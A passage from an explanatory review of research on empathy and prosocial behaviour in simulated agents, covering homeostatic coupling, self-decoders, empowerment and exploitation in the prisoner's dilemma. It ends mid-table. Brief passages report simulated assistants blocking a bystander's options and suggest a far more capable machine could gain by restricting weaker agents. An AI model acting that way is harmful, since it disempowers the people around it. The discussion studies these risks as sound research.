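*L*_base = 10⁻⁴ *L*_recon + 10⁻² *L*_trans + *L*_Q

where the terms are the errors in the reconstructed observation, the predicted state and the predicted value.

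The observing system starts with copies of the encoder, transition model and value network. For each observation, it predicts the result of every action the supposed agent could take and converts the values into action probabilities *P*(*a*). It then averages the predictions *q*:

*p*\*(*s*′ | *s*) = Σ *P*(*a*) *q*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

Training compares this average with the state that actually followed. The full loss has five terms:

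*L*_AE = *L*_KL + 10 *R*_H + 100 *R*_p + 1000 *R*_q + 1000 *R*_Q

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| *L*_KL | A mismatch between the predicted and actual next states |
| *R*_H | Uncertainty about which action the agent took |
| *R*_p | Changes to the encoder copied from the trained agent |
| *R*_q | Changes to the copied transition model |
| *R*_Q | Changes to the copied value network |

Without the penalty on uncertainty, the system could spread its prediction over every direction, which would be the best possible prediction for a random walk but would reveal nothing about an agent. The last three terms keep the system close to the trained agent, so that it looks for movements that something similar could have produced.

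Kuhn and colleagues tested the system on a 15-by-15 grid. They trained one agent to collect three pieces of food and used it as the prior. Another agent, the expert, learned to reach the lower-left edge. The system watched the expert alongside a decoy that moved at random, then had to play the expert's game itself. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the expert's score.

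To do this, the system had to keep what it had learned about how actions change the world while replacing a preference for food with a preference for the edge. It also had to avoid copying the decoy. But its score measures detection only indirectly, through imitation. A decoy that rolled steadily towards a corner, like a ball on a slope, would be a harder test, because its movement would be predictable but purposeless. The comparison with a random walk also doesn't show how much the prior helped. That would require a comparison with a system that started with untrained networks.

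Kuhn and colleagues list other limits. They chose the prior by hand, and it closely resembled the expert in structure. They have not tested what happens as the two become less alike, or how much the results depend on the weights in the loss. The experiment also had only one real agent, whose policy never changed, in an environment the system could fully observe. Their longer-term plan is a joint policy that combines the system's own aims with those it infers. They consider this more principled than self-other overlap training, which has to locate a language model's representations of itself and others before making them more alike.

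### Would a learned reward spread to others anyway?

These systems use themselves as models of other agents because someone designed them to. According to another argument, some of this reuse should happen by default in any agent that learns to predict its own rewards.

The world has far more possible states than an agent can experience, so the agent needs a reward model that generalises to new ones. An efficient world model also uses the same concepts for the agent and for others, since it would be wasteful to learn "falling into a ditch" twice. It therefore represents a partner's fall much like the agent's own. A reward model trained only on the agent's own falls may then predict something bad when the partner falls, and on this view that generalisation error is basic empathy.

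For example, suppose the reward model adds up two weights, one for "a robot is falling" and one for "I am falling". The agent falls and loses 10 points. Both descriptions apply, so a standard learning rule that starts from zero gives each a weight of −5. When the partner falls, only the first description applies, so the model predicts −5, even though the agent has never lost points from a partner's fall.

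The argument predicts that agents will react more strongly to partners that resemble them, and that trained networks will contain units that respond to the same event whichever agent experiences it, like mirror neurons in animals' brains. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports candidates for such units in small networks. Other units combined signals from these candidates with signals that distinguished self from other, and the resulting circuits supported helpful behaviour. The networks learned these distinctions because they had to represent both their own energy and the other agent's distress to predict well.

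The strongest objection is that learning should correct the error. Each time the partner falls, the agent expects to lose points and loses none. In the calculation, learning from both kinds of fall moves the weights to 0 for "a robot is falling" and −10 for "I am falling", so the agent stops reacting when its partner falls. The agent needs only one extra piece of information, about who is falling, and doesn't have to duplicate all its concepts.

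Adults still wince when someone else is hurt, so something must preserve the reaction in people. The brain may generate a real reward or penalty when the prediction fires, with a sign that depends on whether the other person is a friend or a rival. Reversing the sign for rivals would also explain envy of their success and pleasure at their misfortune. But if evolution supplied this mechanism, there is no reason to expect it in a machine unless a designer adds it.

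Even if the error persisted, the agent might learn the wrong thing from it. An agent that sees its partner enjoying food could learn "food is good for me" instead of "it is good when my partner eats", and then compete for the food. The effect would also be weakest with humans, where it matters most, if a machine represented its own states very differently from human ones.

The calculation suggests that a learned reward model can give an agent an initial reaction to others, but ordinary training will tend to remove it. To keep the reaction, a designer could stop the reward model from learning from partners' outcomes, or reward the agent for responding to those outcomes, but the concern would then be designed in rather than arising as a by-product.

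### When the partner expresses itself differently

An agent that uses itself as a model of others is prone to a characteristic mistake called projection error, in which it assumes a partner works the way it does when the partner works differently. Suppose agents give off a signal, such as a sound, that gets louder as their need grows. If the observer's own signal is always twice its need, it estimates a partner's need by halving the partner's signal. A self-decoder, like the one Yoshida and Man gave to simulated agents, learns this kind of rule from the agent's own signals.

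Now suppose the partner's signal is four times its need. When its need is 0.2, it signals 0.8, and the observer estimates a need of 0.4, twice the true value. If drive is the square of need, the observer estimates a drive of 0.16 instead of 0.04. An observer that acts to reduce *D*₁ + *w* · *D*₂ would then behave as if its coupling weight *w* were four times as large as the designer intended.

With two partners, the observer can also help the wrong one:

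| Partner | Need | Signal per unit of need | Signal | Estimated need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reserved | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The reserved partner needs help three times as much, but the observer goes to the expressive one.

Collecting more signals wouldn't help, because every estimate would be wrong by the same factor. The observer must sometimes be able to learn the partner's need in another way. For example, if the expressive partner signals 0.8, takes in 0.2 units of energy and then stops signaling, the observer can infer that the partner's signal is four times its need.

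The observer can combine such occasions with its prior. If it gives its own factor of 2 the weight of four observations, then after four occasions on which the partner's factor was 4, it estimates the factor as (4 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 8 = 3 and interprets a signal of 0.8 as a need of 0.27. After twelve occasions, the estimated factor is 3.5 and the estimated need is 0.23. The self-model provides a usable guess at the first meeting and matters less as evidence accumulates, which is consistent with Cuzzolin's two principles taken together.

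The harm a projection error does depends on how the estimate is used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a wrong reward may work well enough for copying a partner's behaviour, but acting on the partner's preferences requires the right one. If a slight error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour could cause a large error in the inferred reward, the problem might be insurmountable in practice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) works out exactly which errors of this kind a wide class of models can tolerate. Self-simulation needs the same analysis, because an agent that uses its own policy to model a partner is also assuming how the partner's preferences lead to actions.

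### Partners with different bodies or values

If a wheeled robot watches a drone fly over a ditch, the robot's own policy assigns almost no probability to that movement, whatever the goal. A search like SOM's would still return a goal, as inverse planning does when the true goal is missing from its list of candidates. When even the best goal fits poorly, the observer should switch to a separately learned model.

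A designer could also make the self-model cover a wider range of partners. In simulation, an agent can train in many bodies, with different speeds, batteries and sensors, and its policy can take a description of its current body as input. It could then search for the partner's body and goal together, much as agents in the door game could recognise both roles after playing both. But this adds ambiguity, because a robot that avoids a hill might have a weak motor or might want something elsewhere.

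Agents whose needs differ from the learner's are harder to model. EMOTE can exchange one pellet for another because the learner values pellets too, but it cannot supply a kind of value the learner lacks, such as a need for company.

Da Costa and colleagues conclude that when a partner's model of the world has a different structure from the agent's own, the agent must learn that structure instead of adjusting a copy of its own model. They expect an artificial teacher or pupil to need this, for example. This means building a theory of the partner from evidence, and Da Costa and colleagues say that agents that can do this have yet to be developed.

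## Does knowing another's state lead an agent to help?

An agent can estimate a partner's need accurately and still do nothing about it. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents fed a hungry partner only when the partner's hunger counted towards their own drive. Agents that only saw the hunger didn't help because they had almost nothing to gain by relieving it.

### Sharing food through a mesh

The simplest of these simulations is based on an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal. He separated capuchin monkeys with a mesh, gave only one access to food, and found that this monkey would share it. In the simulation, one agent (the Possessor) has food and the other (the Partner) has none. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy falls to Low with a probability of 0.1 on each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats.

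On every step, the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The Partner cannot act. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays Low for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

| Condition | The Possessor observes the Partner's energy | The Partner's drive counts in the Possessor's |
|---|---|---|
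| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the Possessor's drive is

*D* = *D*_possessor + *w* · *D*_partner

with a coupling weight *w* of 0.5. In every condition, the reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. The Possessor's policy was a small recurrent network, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained 20 times in each condition.

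Possessors in the none and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes did not get longer with training. A Partner that starts with High energy and gets no food typically ends the episode after about 20 steps, with an average of ten before its energy falls and ten more at Low. In the affective and full conditions, both agents survived for long periods in episodes capped at 2,000 steps.

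The affective Possessor could not see the Partner's energy, but that energy affected its reward during training, so it learned to pass food often as a precaution. The full Possessor passed food more selectively, when the Partner was Low. Two simple rules illustrate the difference. A Possessor that passes whenever its own energy is High, and otherwise eats, leaves the Partner Low on about 1% of steps and is Low itself on about 9%. If it passes only when it is High and the Partner is Low, the Partner is Low on about 9% of steps and the Possessor on about 1%. Not knowing the Partner's state can therefore make a coupled agent more generous.

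### Working through one choice

Suppose the Possessor's energy is High and the Partner's is Low. Yoshida and Man define each agent's drive as −ln *P*, where *P* is the desirability of its state, which is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The Possessor's drive is therefore about 0.05 and the Partner's is about 3.00. The calculation below uses only their settings but does not appear in their paper.

If the Possessor eats, it stays High and the Partner stays Low. If it passes the food, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor has a 10% chance of falling to Low. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

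| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total at *w* = 0 | Total at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Without coupling, eating gives the lower total whatever the Partner's energy is. With *w* = 0.5, passing is much better. For any *w*, passing adds 0.1 × (3.00 − 0.05) to the Possessor's own drive and subtracts *w* × (3.00 − 0.05) from the Partner's share, so it gives the lower total when *w* exceeds 0.1. The desirabilities cancel out, so the threshold is the probability that the Possessor's energy falls.

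In the other three combinations of energy, passing is better only if *w* is above 1, or above 10 when the Possessor is Low and the Partner is High. So at *w* = 0.5, a Possessor that looks one step ahead feeds itself first and the Partner second.

An agent that looks further ahead needs even less coupling. A fed Partner stays High for ten steps on average, whereas a Possessor that falls to Low can eat on the next step, so over a long run, passing food to a hungry Partner is the better choice at any weight above about 0.01. Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 was far more than this task needed, and comparing it with 0 does not show how helping grows in between.

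### Carrying food to a partner

In the second environment, helping takes several steps. The Possessor moves along a row of five squares, with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. To help, the Possessor has to collect food and carry it to the Partner instead of eating it on the spot. Energy is now continuous and falls by 0.003 per step, as in the earlier worked example. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

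The third environment is a two-dimensional field in which both agents can move, collect food, eat it and pass it on. Energy falls more slowly, by 0.001 per step. On each step, each agent has a 0.0005 chance of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move. An injured agent dies after about 300 steps unless the other feeds it.

In both environments, agents without coupling did not learn to help, and episodes stayed short. Yoshida and Man show one sequence from the field in which a coupled agent collects food, returns to an immobile partner and feeds it until it can move again. In the row of squares, affective Possessors fed the Partner at widely varying energy levels, probably because they could not see when it was hungry.

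### Learning to read the partner's expression

In these experiments, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy as an observation, as part of its drive, or both. Real agents have to infer a partner's energy from outward signs. Yoshida and Man left this problem for future work in the first version of the paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). The 2025 version adds a self-decoder, a network that learns to recover an agent's internal state from its own outward expression.

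Each agent has a fixed network that turns its energy into an "expression" of five numbers, which the other agent can observe. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train the self-decoder on pairs of them without outside labels. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy, and squares the result to estimate the Partner's drive. The estimated drive replaces *D*_partner in the formula.

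Some Possessors observed the Partner through the five numbers directly, and others through the decoded estimate of energy. Yoshida and Man also ran versions in which the decoder kept its random starting parameters. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of squares, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. The affective condition appears once per decoder because an affective Possessor doesn't observe the Partner.

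| Decoder and observation | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, direct expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | – | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained, direct expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained, decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | – | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the cognitive Possessors gave almost no help. The same Partner would need about 75 meals to last 2,812 steps.

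The trained decoder worked because the two agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. If the Partner had expressed hunger differently, the Possessor could have misread its state by interpreting the Partner's expressions as if they were its own. Yoshida and Man did not test this case.

The untrained decoders partly succeeded, which is odd because a random decoder's estimates should be meaningless. With these decoders, both agents in the coupled conditions survived several times longer than without help. Yoshida and Man did not see this effect in the food-sharing task, and suggest that it has to do with energy being continuous.

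One possible explanation is that a random decoder gives the Partner a false set point. If it outputs zero when the Partner's energy is −0.4, the Possessor will try to keep the Partner at −0.4, which is hungry but alive. Another random decoder might output zero only at an energy the Partner couldn't survive, or might never output zero. Survival would then vary greatly between runs, which would fit the wide intervals. If this is right, long survival is a poor measure of whether an agent has correctly inferred its partner's state.

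### A smaller model with removable parts

A trained network makes it hard to see why an agent helps. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a hand-written controller that does not learn. For each possible sequence of actions, the controller predicts its own internal variables and scores the result. These variables include stand-ins for good or bad feeling and for arousal, as well as an error term for energy. The partner's shortage of energy enters through a coupled distress,

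*d* = *d*_self + λ · *d*_other

where each *d* is a shortfall from the set point and λ is the coupling weight.

In the first task, the agent has one item of food and chooses once whether to eat it or pass it to its partner. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. When the weight λ is 0, the agent eats the food and ends at 0.79, while its partner ends at 0.19. The preferred action switches to passing at λ ≈ 0.91. Above that weight, the agent ends at 0.54 and its partner at 0.44.

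This threshold of 0.91 is much higher than the 0.1 in the food-sharing task, partly because the helper gives up more here. Yoshida and Man's Possessor is already full when it passes the food and has only a 10% chance of becoming hungry. Sanyal's agent gives up a meal that would certainly have raised its energy by 0.25. The threshold also depends on the scoring weights and the starting energies, so the 0.91 figure is specific to this setup.

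The second task is set in a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right and a hazard in the middle. The agent plans ten steps ahead in an episode of 18 steps. Without coupling, it fetches the food, eats it and then does nothing while the partner declines. With coupling, it carries the food across and gives it to the partner at step nine. The partner then finishes with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the agent with 0.605 instead of 0.745.

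Sanyal then disabled parts of the controller, much as neuroscientists lesion parts of an animal's brain. The agent stopped helping in both tasks when the coupling was switched off or given the wrong value for the partner's energy. It kept helping after a sham lesion, which changed nothing that mattered. The agent was therefore responding to its partner's actual condition and not just to an extra number in its calculations.

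Coupling did not always save the partner. Sanyal varied the coupling weight λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, along with the metabolic load, which determined how fast energy fell and how much food restored. Under a low load, the agent helped at every nonzero weight, though the harm to itself rose sharply at a weight of 1. Under medium and high loads, it did not rescue the partner at any weight. An agent that takes its partner's distress into account can still lack the time or energy to help.

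All of these outcomes are deterministic. Sanyal repeated each one with 64 random seeds and got the same trajectory every time, so the repeats add no statistical evidence. The study explains how one controller works, but it provides little evidence about how common the result would be among agents that learn.

### Is coupling different from rewarding the partner's welfare?

If a designer pays an agent to help, it is no surprise that the agent helps. Coupling sounds different, because the agent is looking after its own drive, which happens to include its partner's. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, however, the two come to the same thing. Substituting the coupled drive into the homeostatic reward gives

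*r* = β(fall in *D*_possessor) + *w* · β(fall in *D*_partner)

The first term is the reward the Possessor would get without coupling, and the second is a bonus for improving the Partner's condition. An agent trained on the coupled drive would receive the same rewards, and learn the same behaviour, as one trained on its own drive plus this bonus. The 2024 version describes the coupling as a term in the individual's reward function.

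Sanyal argues that coupling in the hand-written controller is not a relabelled bonus for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress lowers the energy the agent predicts for itself and affects the score through the agent's feelings and arousal, and the planner has no separate term for the partner's welfare. This mechanism does differ from an added bonus, but one of the four quantities in the score is the coupled distress, with a weight of −0.4, so the score contains a direct penalty for the partner's distress, −0.4 · λ · *d*_other. The lesions don't show that coupling is more than a bonus, since removing a welfare bonus would also stop the helping.

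Coupling could differ from a bonus if the agent shared its partner's state instead of adding its partner's drive to its own, but the result might be worse. Suppose the agent's energy is at its set point of 0, its partner's is −0.6, and the agent feels the sum of its own energy and half its partner's, which is −0.3. If its drive is the square of that sum, the agent can reduce the drive to zero by eating three meals of 0.1, which leaves it overfed and its partner as hungry as before. With separate drives, only feeding the partner reduces the partner's term, so the agent has a reason to help.

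To write an ordinary bonus for the partner's welfare, a designer has to decide what counts as harm and measure it. An agent with a self-decoder instead estimates its partner's need from what it has learned about itself.

In 2019, Bussmann and colleagues compared the robot that imagines changing places with another agent to an ordinary robot, which they trained in the room with the cat with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat. The penalty also reduced the harm, because someone had anticipated this particular accident. The empathic robot learned from its own collisions that they were bad, but it relied on its designers to construct the view from the cat's position, even when the cat was out of the robot's sight.

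Their second task was about sharing. A robot and a simulated human that moved at random collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4 points, whereas a split of five and four would give the two of them 7.4 points in total.

The robot weighted its own value by a selfishness setting and the human's estimated value by one minus that setting. At a setting of 1 it hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human. The division was most equal at 0.5, which corresponds to a coupling weight of 1. Yoshida and Man's *w* = 0.5 corresponds to a selfishness of two-thirds. In all these methods, someone has to choose the weight, and none derives it from the agent's own needs.

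### Did the Possessor have anything to lose?

In the food-sharing task, the episode ends if the Partner goes hungry for too long. The homeostatic reward gives a selfish Possessor no reason to prevent this, because ending the episode is no worse for it than continuing with the same drive. A well-fed Possessor already has the lowest possible drive, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. The same is true in the row of squares when the Possessor's energy is at the set point.

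A different reward would probably have changed the result. If the Possessor earned 1 point for every step of the episode, it would get about 20 points by ignoring the Partner and up to 2,000 by feeding it. A purely selfish agent should then learn to share. Seeing the Partner's energy would also be useful, because the Possessor could feed the Partner only when it was Low and look after itself the rest of the time. In such a task, knowing another's state would lead an agent to help without any coupling. Similarly, Weis and colleagues' learners cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma for their own benefit after inferring how their partners were playing.

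The two-dimensional field is closer to a fair test of self-interest, because either agent may have an accident and need the other's help. The uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help each other. One likely reason is that most of the benefit of keeping a partner alive came too far in the future to count for much. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.004% of its value. An agent had an accident once in 2,000 steps on average, so its chance of having one in the next 100 steps was only about 5%.

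Reciprocity also gave an agent little incentive to help. Both agents used the same network, so a policy of helping would have benefited both, but the learning algorithm credited each agent's actions only with that agent's own later rewards. Feeding a partner would increase those rewards only if the partner survived and later fed the agent in return.

Sanyal removed this complication by letting the agent's episode continue after its partner died, so any helping had to come from the coupling. The uncoupled agent could see its partner's energy and did nothing, but Sanyal points out that it could not have done otherwise, because with λ = 0 the partner's energy could not affect the score. The comparison usefully checks that nothing else in the controller causes helping, but it is not evidence about what observation might do in a richer agent.

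Much the same applies to the cognitive condition in Yoshida and Man's experiments. Information can change an agent's choice only if it is relevant to the agent's objective. The Partner's energy had no effect on the Possessor's energy and next to none on its future reward, so the Possessor's best action was the same whether or not it knew the Partner's energy. The null result therefore follows almost entirely from the set-up. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* that predicting a partner did not lead agents to cooperate when they gave no weight to the partner's outcomes.

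According to the argument that a learned reward spreads to others by default, a Possessor that had learned to avoid running low on energy might also have reacted when the Partner ran low. It did not, which is some evidence against the argument. However, the Possessor's network received the two energies as separate inputs, so it could easily tell them apart. A fairer test would use agents that perceive their own bodies and others' through the same senses.

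The experiments therefore support the conclusion that an agent needs a reason to act on what it knows. That reason can come from an objective tied to its partner's state, or from a situation in which the agent does better when its partner does, so the experiments don't show that affective empathy is necessary for helping.

### Could care grow out of self-preservation?

In their paper on physical embodiment, Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such situations are normal for any agent that must keep itself alive for a long time. If they are right, a designer might not have to build in the coupling. Their argument has three steps.

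1. An agent that can be damaged or destroyed, and that wants to last, has to keep its options open. The paper measures this with empowerment, the agent's control over its future.
2. Over a long period, restricting other agents usually backfires, because agents that cooperate can reach more futures than agents that fight. Keeping its partners able to act is therefore in the agent's interest.
3. The agent is itself part of the world, and what it counts as "self" depends on what it can predict and coordinate with reliably. A partner that coordinates well enough can become part of what it maintains.

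The first two steps would explain why an agent looks after a useful partner. A mechanic looks after a van for the same reason, and will replace it when repairs cost too much. The third step is meant to turn this into something more like care. It is the least developed step, because an agent can predict and coordinate with something without valuing it. A predator, for example, may predict its prey's movements well and coordinate its own with them.

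Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own. As evidence about care, they cite two simulations, including one by Yoshida and Man in which agents with homeostatic drives failed to help until their designers added the coupling. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that extending the self to include others makes care possible. It may, but in this simulation the designers made that extension, not the agents. Self-maintenance alone, the starting point of the argument, produced no helping in any of the three environments. Because the agents discounted future rewards steeply, this result does not refute a claim about long horizons, but it does not support one either.

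The other simulation, from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022), has an agent and its pet. The agent can walk anywhere and can open or close a fence with a lever. The pet moves at random, but the fence keeps it on one side when closed. The agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, with separate weights on the variety of its own actions and the variety of the states that follow. The agent's description of the world always includes the pet's position.

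When the weight on the variety of states was 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it started. As the weight rose to 1, equal to the weight on actions, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time.

Christov-Moore and colleagues present this as helping without any explicit objective about others, but the agent's behaviour changed because of a term in its objective that the pet's movements affected, much like the coupling weight in the other experiments. The agent with a weight of 0 also had the pet's position in its description of the world, and it did not free the pet.

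That term also makes the pet matter to the agent only as a source of unpredictable movement, and the pet has no needs and cannot be harmed. In another experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the same term attracted agents to a room that pushed them around at random. An agent with this objective might free a box of bouncing balls as readily as a pet, and it would prefer a panicking animal to a sleeping one.

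*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on empowerment. Polani also co-wrote the embodiment paper. The researchers simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and acted to maximise its own empowerment, which is high when its pendulum is balanced upright.

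When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. When they were about equally strong, both could end up upright, although each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have. When the researchers had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other got upright in many more cases, including some in which it was too weak to do so alone.

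These agents looked only 1.3 seconds ahead and could not be damaged, so Shah and colleagues did not test the long-term argument either. But their results do not favour its second step. The stronger agent benefited from restricting the other, and agents cooperated mainly when they were equally matched. A machine much more capable than the people around it would be in the strong pendulum's position.

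Even deliberately empowering one agent can leave others worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to serve one user in a grid world shared with a bystander. Depending on the set-up, the assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, for example by moving boxes into the bystander's way.

Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field could provide a better test of whether care can develop from self-preservation. A researcher could train the agents without coupling and raise the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999, so that a reward 1,000 steps away kept about 90% of its value. If the agents then learned to feed each other, long-term self-interest would be enough to produce helping. To test whether it had also produced care, the researcher could make one agent immune to accidents and continue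 training it. An agent that had come to treat its partner as part of itself should keep feeding it, while one that had helped only so that its partner could feed it after an accident should gradually stop.

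## Can an agent share others' states without being exploited?

An agent that counts a partner's need as its own gives that partner some influence over its actions. A partner that accepts help and never returns it can drain the agent, and one that fakes need can mislead it. The agent might also confuse the partner's state with its own, or find a way to end the shared distress without helping. In the third stage of the proposal, the agent has to avoid these problems while keeping its integrity.

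### The cost of fixed concern

Albarracin and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma to study exploitation. In the August 2026 revision of their study, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Their agents use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise its expected free energy. This quantity is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. Each agent minimises

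(1 − λ) · *G*_self + λ · *G*_other

where *G*_self is minus the payoff the agent expects for itself and *G*_other is minus the payoff it expects for its partner. Agents that learn about their partners also have a term that favours informative actions. At λ = 0 an agent considers only itself, and at λ = 1 only its partner. In the notation used for drives, *w* = λ/(1 − λ).

When two learning agents had the same λ, both cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. But when one agent had λ = 0.6 and its partner had λ = 0, the first kept cooperating while the partner kept defecting. On average, the more caring agent got 4.99 points less per round, almost the largest gap the game allows.

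Better prediction did not protect the agent from exploitation. In another test, an agent with λ = 0.6 faced a partner that always defected. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points per round.

A single round shows why. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*. By cooperating instead of defecting, the agent gives up 1 + *q* points and its partner gains 4 − *q*. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate when λ(4 − *q*) is greater than (1 − λ)(1 + *q*), which simplifies to

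λ > (1 + *q*)/5

Albarracin and colleagues use the same threshold inside the agent's model of its partner. The breakdown below was calculated from their payoffs and does not appear in their paper.

| What the agent expects of its partner | Cost to the agent of cooperating | Gain to the partner | λ needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to defect | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Equally likely to do either | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
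| Certain to cooperate | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

An agent with λ above 0.4 therefore cooperates with every partner, even one that is sure to defect. The threshold is lowest against a sure defector, at 0.2, because the agent has little to lose (defecting would earn it only 1 point) and its partner has the most to gain. Perversely, an agent with λ between 0.2 and 0.4 that looks one round ahead will cooperate with a partner it expects to defect and defect against one it expects to cooperate.

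This may explain an odd pair of results in the study. Learning agents with λ = 0.3 both cooperated in 20% of rounds, but they both cooperated in 78% in a simpler version where each agent always modelled the other as selfish. Albarracin and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, but the threshold predicts a difference in this direction, because a selfish player defects and an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperates with defectors.

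Learning about the partner increased mutual cooperation only slightly. With a partner whose λ was 0.7, it rose from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds for an agent with λ = 0.4, and from 1.8% to 2.2% for one with λ = 0.2. The agent learned what its partner was like but could not change how much it cared about the partner in response. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on the partner's inferred disposition, but have not implemented this.

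Having many partners can also drain an agent. If each partner has a weight of *w* = 0.5, ten partners as hungry as the agent together count five times as much as the agent itself. Albarracin and colleagues propose giving each partner in a group of *N* agents a weight of λ/(*N* − 1), which keeps the total weight on others at λ regardless of group size, but they have not tested this either.

Other forms of concern can also be exploited. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review, reports that agents designed to feel guilt can be exploited by agents without it, and suggests that everyone in the population may need to be alike. A designer can ensure this in a simulation, but not among the agents a robot meets in a public place.

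### Sharing more with partners that help

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (NeurIPS 2024), Kong, Huang and colleagues let agents adjust how much they share. In their algorithm, LASE, each agent gives part of its reward to its partners as gifts, which leaves the group's total reward unchanged. Each agent learns to maximise the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives.

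An agent decides what to give each partner in four steps:

1. It alters its own observation to approximate what the partner sees. A policy network trained on the agent's own experience then estimates how likely the partner was to take each possible action.
2. A value network estimates the agent's future reward, Q, given what everyone actually did.
3. The agent recalculates Q for every action the partner could have taken, and averages the results using the probabilities from step 1.
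4. It subtracts this average from the actual Q. The larger the difference, the more the partner's choice helped compared with what the agent expected.

The agent divides the difference by the number of partners times the gap between the partner's best and worst possible actions. The result is the share of its reward that it gives the partner. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expected its partner to cooperate with probability θ gives the partner a fraction 1 − θ of its reward if the partner cooperates, and nothing if it defects. For example, a partner that the agent thought 40% likely to cooperate receives 60% of the agent's reward when it does.

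Two LASE agents learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93, while ordinary selfish learners learned to defect. Kong and colleagues also tested groups of four in Cleanup, a grid world where apples stop growing if nobody removes waste from a river. In the run they describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples, but it received the largest gifts from the other three. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward got more reward overall but divided it less equally, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality, compared with 0.80 for LASE agents.

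To test for exploitation, Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent with three scripted partners. The agent gave the most to the partner that always cleaned, less to one that moved at random, and the least to one that only tried to collect apples. In another group, the LASE agent played with three selfish learners, and its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. When an agent trained to maximise the group's reward took its place, that agent did all the cleaning and ended up with nothing.

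The formula rewards unexpected cooperation, so a partner could receive more by being unreliable. Once the agent knows that a partner cooperates 90% of the time, it gives that partner 10% of its reward in the rounds when the partner cooperates, or 9% averaged over all rounds. A partner that cooperates half the time gets 50% in half the rounds, or 25% on average. The gifts shrink as cooperation becomes predictable, which may also be why the LASE agents did not quite reach full cooperation.

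### Sharing when fortunes match

Chen and Wang (2019), in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy*, used the similarity of two agents' recent payoffs instead. Their reasoning was that animals that hunt together succeed and fail together, and might come to care about each other as a result. Their Adaptive Empathetic Learner rescales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and sets

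λ = 1 − (2/√*m*) · ‖*X*₁ − *X*₂‖

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ list the two agents' payoffs over the last *m* rounds and ‖*X*₁ − *X*₂‖ is the distance between the lists. The agent then adds λ times its partner's payoff to its own. Here λ can range from −1 to 1. A negative value, which Chen and Wang call counter-empathy, makes the partner's gains count as losses.

They used a window of two rounds and the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Albarracin and colleagues. The table shows the results of their formula for four patterns, each repeated for two rounds.

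| Pattern | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | λ | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
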